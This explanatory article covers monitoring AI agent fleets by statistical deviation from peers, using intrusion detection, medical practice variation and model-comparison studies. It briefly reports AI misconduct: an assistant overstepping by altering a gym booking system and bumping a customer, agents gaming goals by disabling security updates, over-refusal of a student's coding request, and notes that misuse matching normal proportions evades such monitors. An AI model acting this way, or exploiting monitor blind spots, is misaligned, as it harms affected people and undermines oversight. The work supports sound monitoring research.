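# Statistical deviation from peers as evidence of misbehavior in monitoring AI agents

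## What it means to compare an AI agent with its peers

Peer comparison is a method of monitoring AI agents. An operator who runs many agents measures some part of what each one does, works out what is usual for the group, and looks more closely at any agent that lies far from it. Hospitals and police forces have compared their staff similarly for decades, and computer security specialists have applied a related method to people's accounts since the 1980s. The advantage is that nobody has to describe bad behavior in advance, so an agent that does something no one thought to forbid may still stand out. But agents can also stand out for innocent reasons.

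### Agents and their records

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as querying a search engine or database, editing a file, or sending a message. It reads the result of each action and then chooses its next step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists working toward underspecified objectives as a characteristic of these systems. A person asks for a result and the agent chooses the steps, sometimes creating sub-agents to do part of the work. An operator therefore can't check each action against a script, as they could with a scheduled backup.

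The operator has the trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls and results from one agent run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for software logs, has defined fields for the instructions given to the model, the parameters passed to each tool, the text of each search query, and the number of input and output tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a separate entry, called a span, for each call to a model, whether the model answers with text or asks for a tool.

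A monitor can compute simple quantities from these entries, such as how many tool calls an agent makes per task, which files it opens, how often its calls end in an error, and how much it costs to run. Each quantity leaves out most of the trajectory, which operators accept because trajectories are long and repetitive. The log also has gaps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may act outside the part of the system the monitor covers, in which case the log contains the request but little of what followed.

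### A fleet of 1,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each completes 400 tasks a month. The company's monitor counts the tasks in which an agent opens files outside the task's project. Some tasks require this, because projects share code and documents, but others don't. On average, an agent opens outside files in 8 tasks a month, or 2%. Agent A does so in 20.

The agents the company compares with A are A's peer group. Their counts, 1,000 if A's own is included, form the reference distribution, which is the spread of a measured behavior across the peer group. A reference distribution can also come from earlier runs of the same agent, in which case the comparison shows whether A's behavior has changed, not whether it differs from that of other agents.

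A baseline is the model of normal behavior that the operator estimates from the reference distribution. Some operators estimate it only from trusted runs, which someone has already judged good. The simple baseline used here assumes that every task, for every agent, has the same independent 2% chance of involving an outside file. Over 400 tasks, the expected number involving an outside file is 400 × 0.02 = 8. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance from that average due to chance, is √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8.

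The deviation score measures how far an agent is from the baseline, in standard deviations. For agent A it is (20 − 8) / 2.8, or about 4.3. Scores can also be negative. An agent that opened no outside files all month would score about −2.9, which could mean that it acted scrupulously or that it tended to finish tasks without reading what they required.

A flag is a notice that a score has passed a limit the operator set. With a limit of 3, any agent with 17 or more such tasks, including A, raises a flag. A flag does not establish misbehavior. Misbehavior here means action against an agent's instructions, permissions or governing rules, whether or not such action is common among its peers.

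Three rates describe how well flags identify misbehavior. For example, suppose 10 of the 1,000 agents are misbehaving, a base rate of 1%, and the monitor flags 28 agents, including 8 of those 10.

- Recall is the share of misbehaving agents that get flagged: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of well-behaved agents that get flagged: 20 of 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged agents that really are misbehaving: 8 of 28, or about 29%.

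The last two are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same 20 false alarms. But they have different denominators, so a monitor with a low false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the agents it flags. An operator can't calculate any of the three without knowing which agents misbehaved, and that requires an investigation or a test with planted misbehavior.

### From user accounts to agents

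The method entered computing as a way to catch intruders who use stolen passwords. Such an intruder passes every identity check but will probably use the account differently from its owner. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that many later systems drew on. Such a system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, matches each new audit record (a log entry of who did what on the machine) to the right profile, updates the profile when necessary, and reports anomalies. Separate rules cover known forms of misuse.

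*NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes a system that Los Alamos National Laboratory had in operation by 1990. The system condensed the network's activity into weekly profiles, one for each user and one for the whole network, and compared them with rules that experts had written. The profiles reduced security auditors' manual work, but the experts still decided what counted as suspicious when they wrote the rules.

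*Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse* (Helman and Liepins, 1993) proves a limit on what a purely statistical detector can achieve without such rules. It treats the transactions on a computer as the output of two random processes, one normal and one misuse, and defines detection as picking out the transactions most likely to have come from the misuse process. The difference between the two probability densities, taken over the whole range of possible transactions, bounds the accuracy of any detector. If misuse consists of the same actions as honest work, in the same proportions, no detector that uses only those actions can separate them. In the fleet, counting how often agents open outside files would not reveal an agent that steals data but, like its peers, opens them in 2% of its tasks.

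Their set-up also shows that a deviation score such as A's 4.3 is incomplete evidence of misuse, because it depends only on N. The score measures how improbable a count is in normal work, but whether the count points to misuse also depends on M, and operators seldom have enough confirmed cases to estimate M. A pattern that is rare in normal work can be even rarer in misuse. Helman and Liepins also assumed that both processes stay the same over time, but an agent's behavior can shift whenever someone changes its model, tools or instructions.

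Corporate security teams adopted behavioral profiling on a large scale, mostly to monitor employees. A typical product learns which systems a person uses, when they log in and how much data they move, and raises an alert when the pattern changes. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* (2026), Findlay Whitelaw, an executive at Exabeam, which sells such software, explains why these profiles fit agents badly. Activity at 3 a.m. may be a warning sign in an employee, but it is ordinary in an agent, as is contact with dozens of services within seconds. Whitelaw concludes that an agent's behavior should be compared with what is usual for that specific agent.

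Comparing an agent with its own past behavior requires a history, and many agents have hardly any. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a security chief at a software company who gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that exists only while someone needs it. An agent created for a single job has no history from which to build a profile, so its peers are the only available standard. Agents are also more alike than colleagues in an office. A thousand of them may run on the same model, which removes many innocent sources of difference but also lets one fault appear in all of them.

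In their joint guidance of May 2026, security agencies advise operators to use rules or "behavioural baselines" to find unusual patterns and to trigger alerts or pauses. It is less clear how far companies have got with this. The best-publicized figures come from a survey of security professionals that Abnormal AI, a security company, commissioned and published in November 2026. Asked where their organizations would invest most in behavioral monitoring over the next two years, 43% named AI agents, more than three times the share for the next answer. Yet *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% called their organizations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents.

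Abnormal AI has a stake in the result. A month earlier it released a product called AI Agent Security (Lagonsin, 2026, *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*), and a widespread failure to baseline agents gives companies a good reason to buy one. The answers are also self-assessments, and they are hard to reconcile. About two in five respondents rated their organizations very or extremely effective at the same task, which leaves few in the middle. About 72% thought their organizations were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from software identities than from people, although by Pogorelec's account only around half keep baselines for agents, while 76% keep them for user sign-ins. The survey is decent evidence that companies want to monitor agents this way, but weak evidence of how well they do it, because nobody checked the baselines.

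### Why agent A might have 20

The first explanation to examine is chance. Agents vary even when their work is the same. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that identical prompts can lead to different actions, partly because models choose their output with an element of randomness. If every task carried the same 2% chance, a given agent would reach 20 or more in about one month out of 4,700. But the company picked A out of 1,000 agents because its count was high, and in a fleet that size at least one agent would reach 20 by luck in roughly one month out of five. Chance is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for A. A second month of data would help, because if luck produced the 20, A's next count should fall back to somewhere near 8.

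If the count stays high, three explanations remain.

One possibility is misbehavior. Agent A may be reading files it isn't permitted to read, either because an outsider planted instructions in a document it processed or because it found a shortcut. An agent can take a shortcut without anyone intending harm. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got what they wanted but had not approved these methods, and the agent could not undo what it had done.

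Another possible explanation is that A differs from its peers for a legitimate reason. The company may have given A the tasks that involve shared code, and 20 could be low for that work. Or A may check related projects before changing anything, while other agents do not. Honest practitioners differ in such habits, as research has repeatedly found among doctors who treat similar patients.

The remaining possibility is that the baseline is bad. The 8 may come from months before the company split its projects into smaller ones. Every agent needs more outside files after the split, and A may simply have been moved to the smaller projects first. Or most of the 1,000 agents may write summaries and hardly open files. A healthcare security leader in the Abnormal AI survey described a similar problem with people, where an authorized user may enter the system several times in three months and then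 stay away for six months or a year. A baseline built on one busy quarter makes that person's return look suspicious, even though nothing about the person has changed.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Of A's 12 tasks above the average, nine might come from shared code and three from reading files it had no legitimate reason to read. An investigator who stops after finding the shared code would correctly explain the nine tasks but miss the misbehavior in the other three. It would also be a mistake to treat all 20 tasks as suspect because of those three.

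### Unusual and wrong

A deviation score measures how uncommon an agent's behavior is among its peers. This is independent of whether rules and permissions allow the behavior, so an agent's behavior can be common and allowed, common and forbidden, rare and allowed, or rare and forbidden.

| | Within the rules | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| **Common among peers** | Agents open the files of their own project to do their tasks | Most agents told to keep servers running switch off security updates, to avoid restarts |
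| **Rare among peers** | One agent stops to ask a person before deleting records, where the others go ahead | One agent copies another project's customer records to an outside address |

Monitoring for deviation works as intended in the top-left and bottom-right cells, where usual conduct is acceptable and unusual conduct is not. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the security updates example to illustrate specification gaming, their term for meeting the letter of a goal against its intention. If one agent in 1,000 skipped its updates, it would stand out, but if most did, skipping them would be part of the baseline and an agent that installed them would look unusual.

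The agent that stops to ask is in a similar position. The same guidance advises operators to make agents halt and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer, so this agent is doing what a careful operator should want. If the other agents in the fleet continue without asking, it will have more interruptions, slower tasks and a high deviation score, and a more sensitive monitor would flag it sooner.

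Agent A belongs in the bottom row because it had 20 tasks, compared with an average of 8. Its column depends on which files it opened and what its instructions allowed, and the monthly count doesn't include that information.

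## How much honest practitioners differ, in medicine and among AI models

A high deviation score is strong evidence of misbehavior only if the well-behaved members of a peer group act much alike. Researchers have compared doctors with one another for almost ninety years, and good doctors often differ. Two competent doctors with similar patients can make very different decisions, each believing that theirs is good practice. Medical researchers have found ways to tell how much of the difference comes from the patients and how much from the doctors. An operator with an unusual agent similarly needs to know how much of the difference comes from the agent's tasks and how much from the agent itself.

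### Tonsils in England, New York and Vermont

Tonsillectomy, the surgical removal of the tonsils, was for several decades the main reason British children went to hospital, as Dwyer-Hemmings recounts in *'A Wicked Operation'?* (2018). In *The Incidence of Tonsillectomy in School Children* (1938), the English physician J. Alison Glover compared operation rates across the school districts of England and Wales. Some districts had many times the rate of similar districts. Glover found no link between the rates and poverty, overcrowding, housing or climate. The most telling case was Hornsey, a borough on the edge of London, where the number of operations fell to about a tenth of its earlier level after a new school medical officer took over. The drop was too fast to be explained by an improvement in the children's throats. Glover attributed the differences between districts to medical opinion.

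The epidemiologist Kerr White came across Glover's papers years later. In an interview for the *History of Health Services Research Project*, he recalled thinking that either the children in some towns were sicker or the doctors were different.

A 1934 study by the American Child Health Association held the children constant by showing the same ones to several doctors. It covered 1,000 New York schoolchildren, 61% of whom had already lost their tonsils. School doctors examined the other 390 or so and recommended surgery for a little under half of them. The association then sent the children they had passed as healthy to a second group of doctors, who recommended surgery for a little under half of those. A third group did the same with the remainder. After three rounds, only 65 of the 1,000 children still had their tonsils and no recommendation to remove them. *Indications for tonsillectomy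 stratified by the level of evidence* quotes Harry Bakwin, who in 1945 cited the study as proof that indiscriminate tonsillectomy was absurd.

If the doctors had been recognizing a fixed group of sick children, the second round should have turned up few cases, because the first had already picked them out. Instead, the results resemble random selection. An examiner who chose 45% of the children at random in each of three rounds would leave 390 × 0.55³, or about 65, unchosen. The doctors may not have chosen at random, though. Enlarged tonsils come in degrees, and a doctor who expects to find disease in half of all children may lower the bar until half of them qualify. Either way, a monitor that compared the doctors' rates would have found nothing unusual, because every group recommended surgery about equally often, even though they disagreed about which children needed it. Similarly, two agents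 in the fleet could each open outside files in 8 tasks a month while only one of them had good reasons.

In the early 1970s, John Wennberg, a doctor trained in epidemiology, directed a program to improve health care in Vermont. He and Alan Gittelsohn grouped the state's towns into 13 areas according to the hospital that residents used most, and measured how much care the residents of each area received. Because they counted care by where patients lived, a hospital didn't look unusual merely because it drew patients from far away. The researchers expected to find places with too little care, according to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* (Bronner and Goodman, 2022). *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973) instead reported wide variation among neighboring communities in resources, services and spending.

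The starkest figures were again for tonsillectomy. Dentzer (1991) reports in *Doctor Wennberg's Uncertainty Principle* that 7% of children under 16 in Middlebury had the operation, compared with 65% in Morrisville. Wennberg's children went to school in Waterbury, where 20% of children had lost their tonsils by the age of 15. Mahar writes in *Braveheart* that if the family had lived about 100 yards further north, the children would have gone to school in Stowe, where the figure was 70%.

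Five local doctors performed the Morrisville operations. According to Dentzer, they didn't know they differed from the rest of Vermont, and they operated because they thought it was good medicine. The figures astonished them, and after reading up on the subject they decided to operate less. This account comes largely from Wennberg and appeared in the alumni magazine of the college where he taught. Doctors who earn fees from an operation also have a reason to think well of it, though Middlebury's doctors presumably had the same incentive.

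None of this was misbehavior in the sense that applies to the agents, because no rule limited the number of tonsillectomies. But many Morrisville children probably had an operation they didn't need. The comparison with peers had revealed a real problem, though not misconduct.

Sicker children or more demanding parents could still have explained some of Vermont's differences. To check, Wennberg and Fowler (1977), in *A Test of Consumer Contribution to Small Area Variations in Health Care*, surveyed about 2,300 homes in six areas of the state, with a response rate of 87%. Age-adjusted hospital admissions ranged from 127 to 220 per 1,000 people across these areas, but residents had similar incomes, insurance and backgrounds. Chronic illness differed slightly, but not in a way that matched hospital use. In every area, between 71% and 77% of people saw a doctor in a year, so the large differences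 arose after patients reached the doctor. The survey covered only six areas and relied on people's reports of their own illnesses, but its results suggest that differences among patients are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Much smaller differences in habit would cause many more false alarms in the fleet's monitor. If every agent had the baseline's 2% chance per task, a limit of 17 tasks would flag about 3 well-behaved agents in 1,000 each month. Now suppose half of the agents habitually check related projects and open outside files in 3% of their tasks, while the other half do so in 1%. The fleet's average is still 8 tasks a month, but about 50 well-behaved agents in 1,000 reach 17, nearly all of them habitual checkers. Statistical tests can detect this extra spread, but not whether the habits causing it are honest.

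### Which differences are faults

Wennberg and his colleagues came to think that what a difference in practice means depends on the kind of care. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* (Goodman and Goodman, 2017) describes their resulting framework, which classifies care as effective, preference-sensitive or supply-sensitive.

Effective care has large benefits and small risks. Examples are childhood vaccination and aspirin after a heart attack. The right rate is close to 100% of the patients who qualify, so a low rate is a fault even if peers have the same rate. Suppose the average hospital gives aspirin to 70% of its heart attack patients. A hospital at 70% then has a deviation score of zero even though it is failing nearly a third of these patients, while a hospital at 100% may be flagged. The equivalent for an agent is any step its instructions require every time, such as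 getting approval before it deletes records. An operator should measure such a step against the requirement rather than the peer average.

Preference-sensitive care involves a choice between options with different benefits and harms. Wennberg's group studied surgery for an enlarged prostate, a condition that makes urination difficult but rarely kills. In some Maine communities more than half of men had the operation by age 85, compared with 15% in others. Some urologists operated early to prevent worse illness later, while others operated only to relieve symptoms. The group's model, as Dentzer reports, undermined the case for operating early as prevention. For a 70-year-old, immediate surgery shortened life by about a month on average, but once symptom relief was counted, it added the equivalent of nearly three months of good health. Whether a man should have the surgery depends on how much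 the symptoms bother him and how he feels about the risk of incontinence. When 284 patients in Denver watched a video in which men described both choices, all but about 30 decided to wait.

When an operation depends on the patient's preferences, there is no single right rate for it. Goodman and Goodman define the right rate for a population as whatever informed patients would choose on average, which can differ between places. A surgeon with a high rate may have patients who want surgery or may be deciding for them, and a surgeon with an average rate may also be deciding for patients. AI agents make many choices that depend on the user's preferences, such as whether to ask a question or make a reasonable guess. For these choices, the user's wishes are a better standard than what other agents usually do.

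Supply-sensitive care depends on what is available. A doctor can adjust the treatment of a patient with worsening heart failure and monitor them at home, or admit them to hospital. Doctors admit more of these patients where there are more beds, usually without being aware of the influence. Bronner and Goodman describe a comparison of the teaching hospitals of Boston and New Haven, both with excellent reputations. Boston's doctors used about twice as many resources on their patients, and most of the extra beds went to patients whose admission was a matter of judgment, but death rates were virtually the same. Nobody in Boston had broken a rule, and the remedy was up to whoever decided how many beds to build. Similarly, an agent with standing permission to read every project will probably open more outside files than one that must request access each time. If agent A has broader permissions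 than its peers, its 20 tasks may be evidence about the person who set the permissions.

### Divergence where the right answer is unclear

Wennberg explained why tonsillectomy varies so much more than other operations with the professional-uncertainty hypothesis, which holds that doctors' practices differ where they don't know, or don't agree on, what works. An early version appears in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *modus operandi* (1984), where the range of variation reflects how much doctors disagree about diagnosing and treating a condition.

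Hip fractures fit the hypothesis. Doctors diagnose almost all of them and almost always operate, so surgery rates follow the number of fractures and vary little between regions. Hernia repairs and admissions for heart attacks also tended to occur at similar rates across Vermont, while hysterectomy and back surgery varied as erratically as tonsillectomy. Wennberg and colleagues compared seven operations in New England, southern Norway and the West Midlands of England, and found that mostly the same ones varied most in all three places, despite very different health systems.

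The hypothesis is not circular, because variation is not the only sign of uncertainty. The New York doctors disagreed about children they had examined in person, and Wennberg and Fowler cite separate research in which doctors interpreted the same clinical signs and test results differently. A more serious objection is that uncertainty explains why doctors can differ but not what they decide. Dwyer-Hemmings argues that money and institutions did more than medical theory to entrench tonsillectomy in Britain. Doctors commonly earned a fee for each operation into the 1940s, and school inspections supplied them with candidates. Both explanations could be right, since a fee has the most influence on a decision when the evidence doesn't settle it.

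If the hypothesis is broadly correct, the same deviation score deserves different weight for different behaviors. A hospital that operates on only half of its hip fractures should have to explain why, whereas a surgeon who performs back surgery at twice the average rate may just hold one side of an unsettled debate. For agents, deviation should likewise count for more when the instructions settle the behavior than when they leave it to judgment. The instructions for agent A's fleet might forbid opening another project's customer records but leave open whether to consult that project's documentation. A monitor that counts both as outside files would combine strong evidence of misbehavior with weak evidence.

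### Patients who moved and radiologists who missed more

Comparing similar towns can't fully rule out differences between patients, because no two populations are identical. In *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (2016), Amy Finkelstein, Matthew Gentzkow and Heidi Williams addressed this problem by using records from Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, to follow patients who moved. Suppose a patient moves from a region where the average person uses $8,000 of care a year to one where the average is $10,000. The patient's use should stay at about $8,000 if the regions differ only because of their patients, but rise to about $10,000 if they differ only because of their doctors and hospitals.

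After moving, patients used an amount of care about halfway between what was typical in their old and new regions. The researchers attributed 40% to 50% of the variation between regions to patients, including their health and preferences, and the rest to the places. The method assumes that people don't move to high-spending regions just as they fall ill, although if they did, their use of care would often rise before the move. It also combines everything about a place into one effect, including surgeons' habits and the number of hospital beds.

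The result suggests that Vermont was unusual. Its residents were so alike that differences among them could explain little of the difference in care, but Americans in different parts of the country are less alike. An operator can run a similar test deliberately by giving agent A's tasks to an agent with an ordinary count. If that agent opens outside files in 14 of them, the tasks account for half of A's excess over the average of 8.

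David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu's *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022) examines differences among radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in emergency departments of the US veterans' health system. Patients reached radiologists more or less by chance, so radiologists at the same place had, on average, equally sick patients. The radiologists could still differ in their threshold, meaning how sure they had to be before they diagnosed pneumonia, or in their skill at telling the sick from the healthy.

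Chan and his colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. Equally skilled radiologists who differed only in their thresholds for diagnosis would show the opposite pattern, because a lower threshold catches more cases. By their estimate, skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

Less skilled radiologists diagnose more pneumonia, which is a sensible response to their own uncertainty. Suppose that 100 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, and that missing a case does 19 times as much harm as treating a healthy person. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the chance of pneumonia exceeds 1 in 20. A perfect radiologist diagnoses exactly the 100 sick patients. A radiologist who can learn nothing from an X-ray can only put each patient's chance of pneumonia at 1 in 10, and so should diagnose all 1,000. The only harm is then 900 unnecessary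 treatments.

Now suppose the hospital notices this large deviation and orders every radiologist to diagnose 10% of patients. The perfect radiologist changes nothing. The unskilled one has to pick 100 patients at random, which on average means treating 90 healthy people and missing 90 sick ones. The harm doubles to 90 + 90 × 19, or 1,800, even though both radiologists now have the same diagnosis rate and a deviation score of zero.

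Real differences in skill are far smaller than this, but Chan and his colleagues similarly concluded from their data that policies that improved skill did better than uniform guidelines for decisions. The same reasoning applies to an agent that asks a person before it deletes records. If it runs on a weaker model and is worse at recognizing which deletions are safe, it ought to ask more often than its peers. An operator who pushes it toward the fleet's average removes that safeguard without making the agent any better at recognizing safe deletions.

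### The dispute over unwarranted variation

Researchers call a difference in care unwarranted if illness, patient preference and medical evidence don't explain it. Wennberg and his colleagues at Dartmouth have long argued that much of the variation in care is unwarranted. Goodman and Goodman hold that differences between populations generally matter less than professional uncertainty and doctors' practice styles. The Dartmouth researchers also point to places like Boston, where more care brought no visible reduction in deaths. In the *BMJ* in 2011, Wennberg urged health providers to make identifying and reducing unwarranted variation a priority.

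Critics reply that patients differ more than the Dartmouth work allowed. The economist Louise Sheiner compared US states in *Why the Geographic Variation in Health Care Spending Cannot Tell Us Much about the Efficiency or Quality of Our Health Care System* (2014). She attributed most of the variation in Medicare spending to social and economic conditions that affect how much care people need, and to how Medicare interacts with the rest of the health system. The study of patients who moved falls between the two positions, since it attributes more of the variation to patients than the strongest Dartmouth claims do, and more to places than Sheiner does.

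Researchers don't observe unwarranted variation directly. They adjust for the differences they can measure and treat what remains as unwarranted, so they wrongly attribute the effects of any illness missing from the records to the doctors. An operator who adjusts agents' scores for task difficulty has the same problem with any difficulty the logs don't capture.

Even a convincing estimate of unwarranted variation would not identify the right rate. A 2015 government report found that children's tonsillectomy rates still varied 6.5-fold between areas of Australia. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* argues that much of such a disparity is unwarranted, because children who live near one another under similar health policies shouldn't differ so much in their needs. But it concedes that studies of small areas can't determine the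 appropriate rate. Less variation doesn't necessarily mean better care, either. A reader responding to *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* drew on Spanish experience to observe that variation can shrink while use rises everywhere, as areas with low rates catch up with those that overuse a treatment.

The case that variation in care is unwarranted is strongest where researchers have shown that the patients are similar and that the extra care doesn't help them. Vermont's tonsillectomies come close to meeting both conditions, but differences in total spending across a country do not.

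### Twelve AI models and their outliers

The closest AI counterpart to these studies concerns models answering requests, not agents at work. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models on more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. A model can do as the user asks or protect the company from a bad decision, but it can't fully do both.

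For each request and each of the two values, the researchers had a model write a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then placed all twelve models' answers on it. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value gave the larger one. If six models score 5 and six score 1, the disagreement is 2. They counted 1.5 or more as high. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so high disagreement means that at least two models are 3 or more points apart, which is the distance from neutral to either extreme.

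More than 70,000 requests produced substantial divergence across most of the models. That is a large share, but the researchers wrote the requests to divide the models, so it is weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use. It does show that models from leading companies, like doctors, can differ widely when their instructions don't settle the matter.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the models or their rules were at fault. Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which publishes a specification of how its models should behave. The same three AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied, though one of them, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five being tested. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed strongly, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed little. When five models try different approaches and all break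 the rules, the rules may be impossible to follow. The researchers did find contradictions in the rules, such as between an instruction to assume that users have good intentions and restrictions on risky information.

So divergence was a much better sign of a faulty rule than agreement was, though not a certain one. In a sample of 1,000 requests that divided the OpenAI models, all five passed in 17.9% of cases, all five failed in 5.1%, and the results were mixed in the other 77%. Many of the failures in the mixed cases may be due to particular models rather than a faulty rule. The judgments were also uncertain, since any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time and the failures include answers they found merely ambiguous. The researchers traced most of the judges' disagreements to different readings of the same rule rather than carelessness, which makes them similar to the disagreements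 among the New York doctors.

Sometimes the models gave different answers that were all acceptable. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defense, every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some then suggested other ways to stay safe, and others just refused. The specification allowed both, though a user would probably have preferred the suggestions.

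The study also counted a response as an outlier if its score differed by at least 4 points from those of at least 9 of the other 11 models. Grok 4, from xAI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, produced the most outliers, for nearly opposite reasons. Grok 4 told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, which the researchers classed as clear misalignment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of three Claude models that wouldn't simply write a short sorting program for a student with a deadline and offered a lesson instead. The deviation score was high in both cases, so researchers had to read the answers to tell whether a model had been too compliant or too cautious.

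The make-up of the group affected which models could be outliers. Up to three models that answer alike can all qualify, because each still differs from the other nine, but five can't. The panel had five Claude models and five from OpenAI, so a habit shared by all five models from either company could never count as an outlier, however strange it was. Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were each their company's only model on the panel, so this limit didn't apply to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's place near the top of the outlier count shows that models from the same company don't always answer alike, but a count from this panel is not a fair ranking of companies.

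All twelve models are now old. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compared six, including the newer GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max. Each model answered 300 requests in two versions, one plain and one with added pressure, and all six then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. Any peer comparison would flag GPT-5 on one result. When pressed to reveal the reasoning behind an answer, it gave the answer but withheld the reasoning on 99 of 100 requests, while the other five models did so on none of their 500. This category of response was defined from GPT-5's own answers, which inflates its rate somewhat but can't explain so large a difference. A company rule is a more likely cause than a malfunction, since OpenAI has generally kept its models' raw reasoning from users.

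Another set of requests tested how much a clear instruction reduces variation. In the plain version, users asked for help with something mildly questionable and treated the ethics as irrelevant. Llama 3.3 rejected that framing on 77 of 100 requests, DeepSeek-R1 on 57, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 37 and Qwen3.7-Max on 25. When users explicitly told the models to leave ethics out, Gemini rejected the framing once and the other three never did. The judges agreed less on the plain requests, so the individual rates are approximate, but a spread of about 50 points almost disappeared. This is roughly what the professional-uncertainty hypothesis would predict.

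Claude Opus 4.7 objected to the instruction or refused it on 25 of 100 requests, and GPT-5 did so on 21. The other four models had stopped raising ethical concerns, so a monitor that looks for deviation from peers would have flagged only the two that still raised them.

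## Choosing the comparison group and allowing for the work done

Agent A debugs software. The fleet has 100 debugging agents, which open files outside the task's project in 18 tasks a month on average, because faults often lie in code that several projects share. The other 900 agents average about 6.9, so the fleet average is 8. Each of a debugging agent's tasks therefore has a 4.5% chance of involving an outside file. The standard deviation over 400 tasks is √(400 × 0.045 × 0.955), or about 4.1, so A's deviation score is (20 − 18) / 4.1, or about 0.5, compared with 4.3 when A was measured against the whole fleet.

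A's behavior is the same in both calculations. About a third of debugging agents would reach 20 in a given month by chance, so the count is no longer a reason to suspect A. It doesn't show that A behaved well either, because it doesn't include which files A opened.

### One agent, many groups

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An individual belongs to many groups, and an event can be common in one and rare in another, so the individual's probability depends on which group we use. Agent A is a debugging agent, but it may also be one of 300 agents on a new model version and one of 40 that serve the payments team, and each of these groups has its own average.

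A narrower comparison group can be more informative, but the narrowest possible group allows no comparison. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, gives the example of James Smith, who wonders whether he will live past 65. Knowing that Smith is from Liverpool helps if people there live longer or shorter lives than the English in general, and knowing whether his part of the city is leafy or deprived helps further. But there is always another detail to add, and eventually the group contains only Smith and provides no general frequency. Similarly, the only agent that matches A in every respect is A itself, and its deviation from its own count is always zero.

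Narrow groups cause trouble well before that point. Chance typically shifts the average of a group of 100 debugging agents by about 0.4 tasks. With four agents, the shift is about 2 tasks, and the operator can no longer tell whether the agent or the group's average is unusual. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) proposes choosing the group with the methods statisticians use to choose between models. These methods generally reward a model for fitting the data and penalize it for complexity, so a finer grouping is worth using only if it improves predictions by more than the penalty. Cheng also warns that people can manipulate statistics if no principle governs the choice of group. Someone who wants to keep A running can probably find a group in which A looks ordinary, so an operator should choose the groups before anyone sees the scores.

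In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects all the informative accounts of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. Part of his answer is that probabilities are always conditional. The probability that A reaches 20 tasks given that it belongs to the fleet is different from the probability given that it debugs software, so on this view 4.3 and 0.5 don't contradict each other. Hájek conceded that this leaves open which probability should guide a decision. A monitor's purpose narrows the choice. The operator wants to know whether A had a legitimate reason to open so many files, so the best comparison group is one whose members had such reasons about as often as A did. The debugging agents come much closer to this than the fleet does.

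An operator with many agents also has an advantage over someone judging a single case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the reference class problem shrinks when one makes predictions about many individuals at once, although it remains for any one of them. If two ways of grouping the fleet give different predictions for hundreds of agents, the operator can use next month's counts to see which was closer overall, but not which was right about A.

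A risk score that is accurate for one set of groups may not be accurate for another. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, the predicted risks match how often the event happens. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that people belong to many groups at once, so a calibrated score need not mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. An operator could calibrate scores for debugging agents and for summarizing agents, and the same score could still overstate the risk for agents on one model version and understate it for those on another.

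When the individual being compared is a person, the comparison can affect a prison sentence, as a well-known court case shows. In 1991 customs officers at New York's JFK Airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.4 grams of heroin in 103 swallowed balloons. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, for which there were no records. The trial judge turned to data on 117 other people caught smuggling heroin from Nigeria in the same way. A government expert used a computer to pick seven of their loads at random and add them up, repeating this 100,000 times. The expert estimated a 75% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2.7 kilograms on the seven trips. The judge settled on a total of one to three kilograms for all eight trips and a sentence of 151 months.

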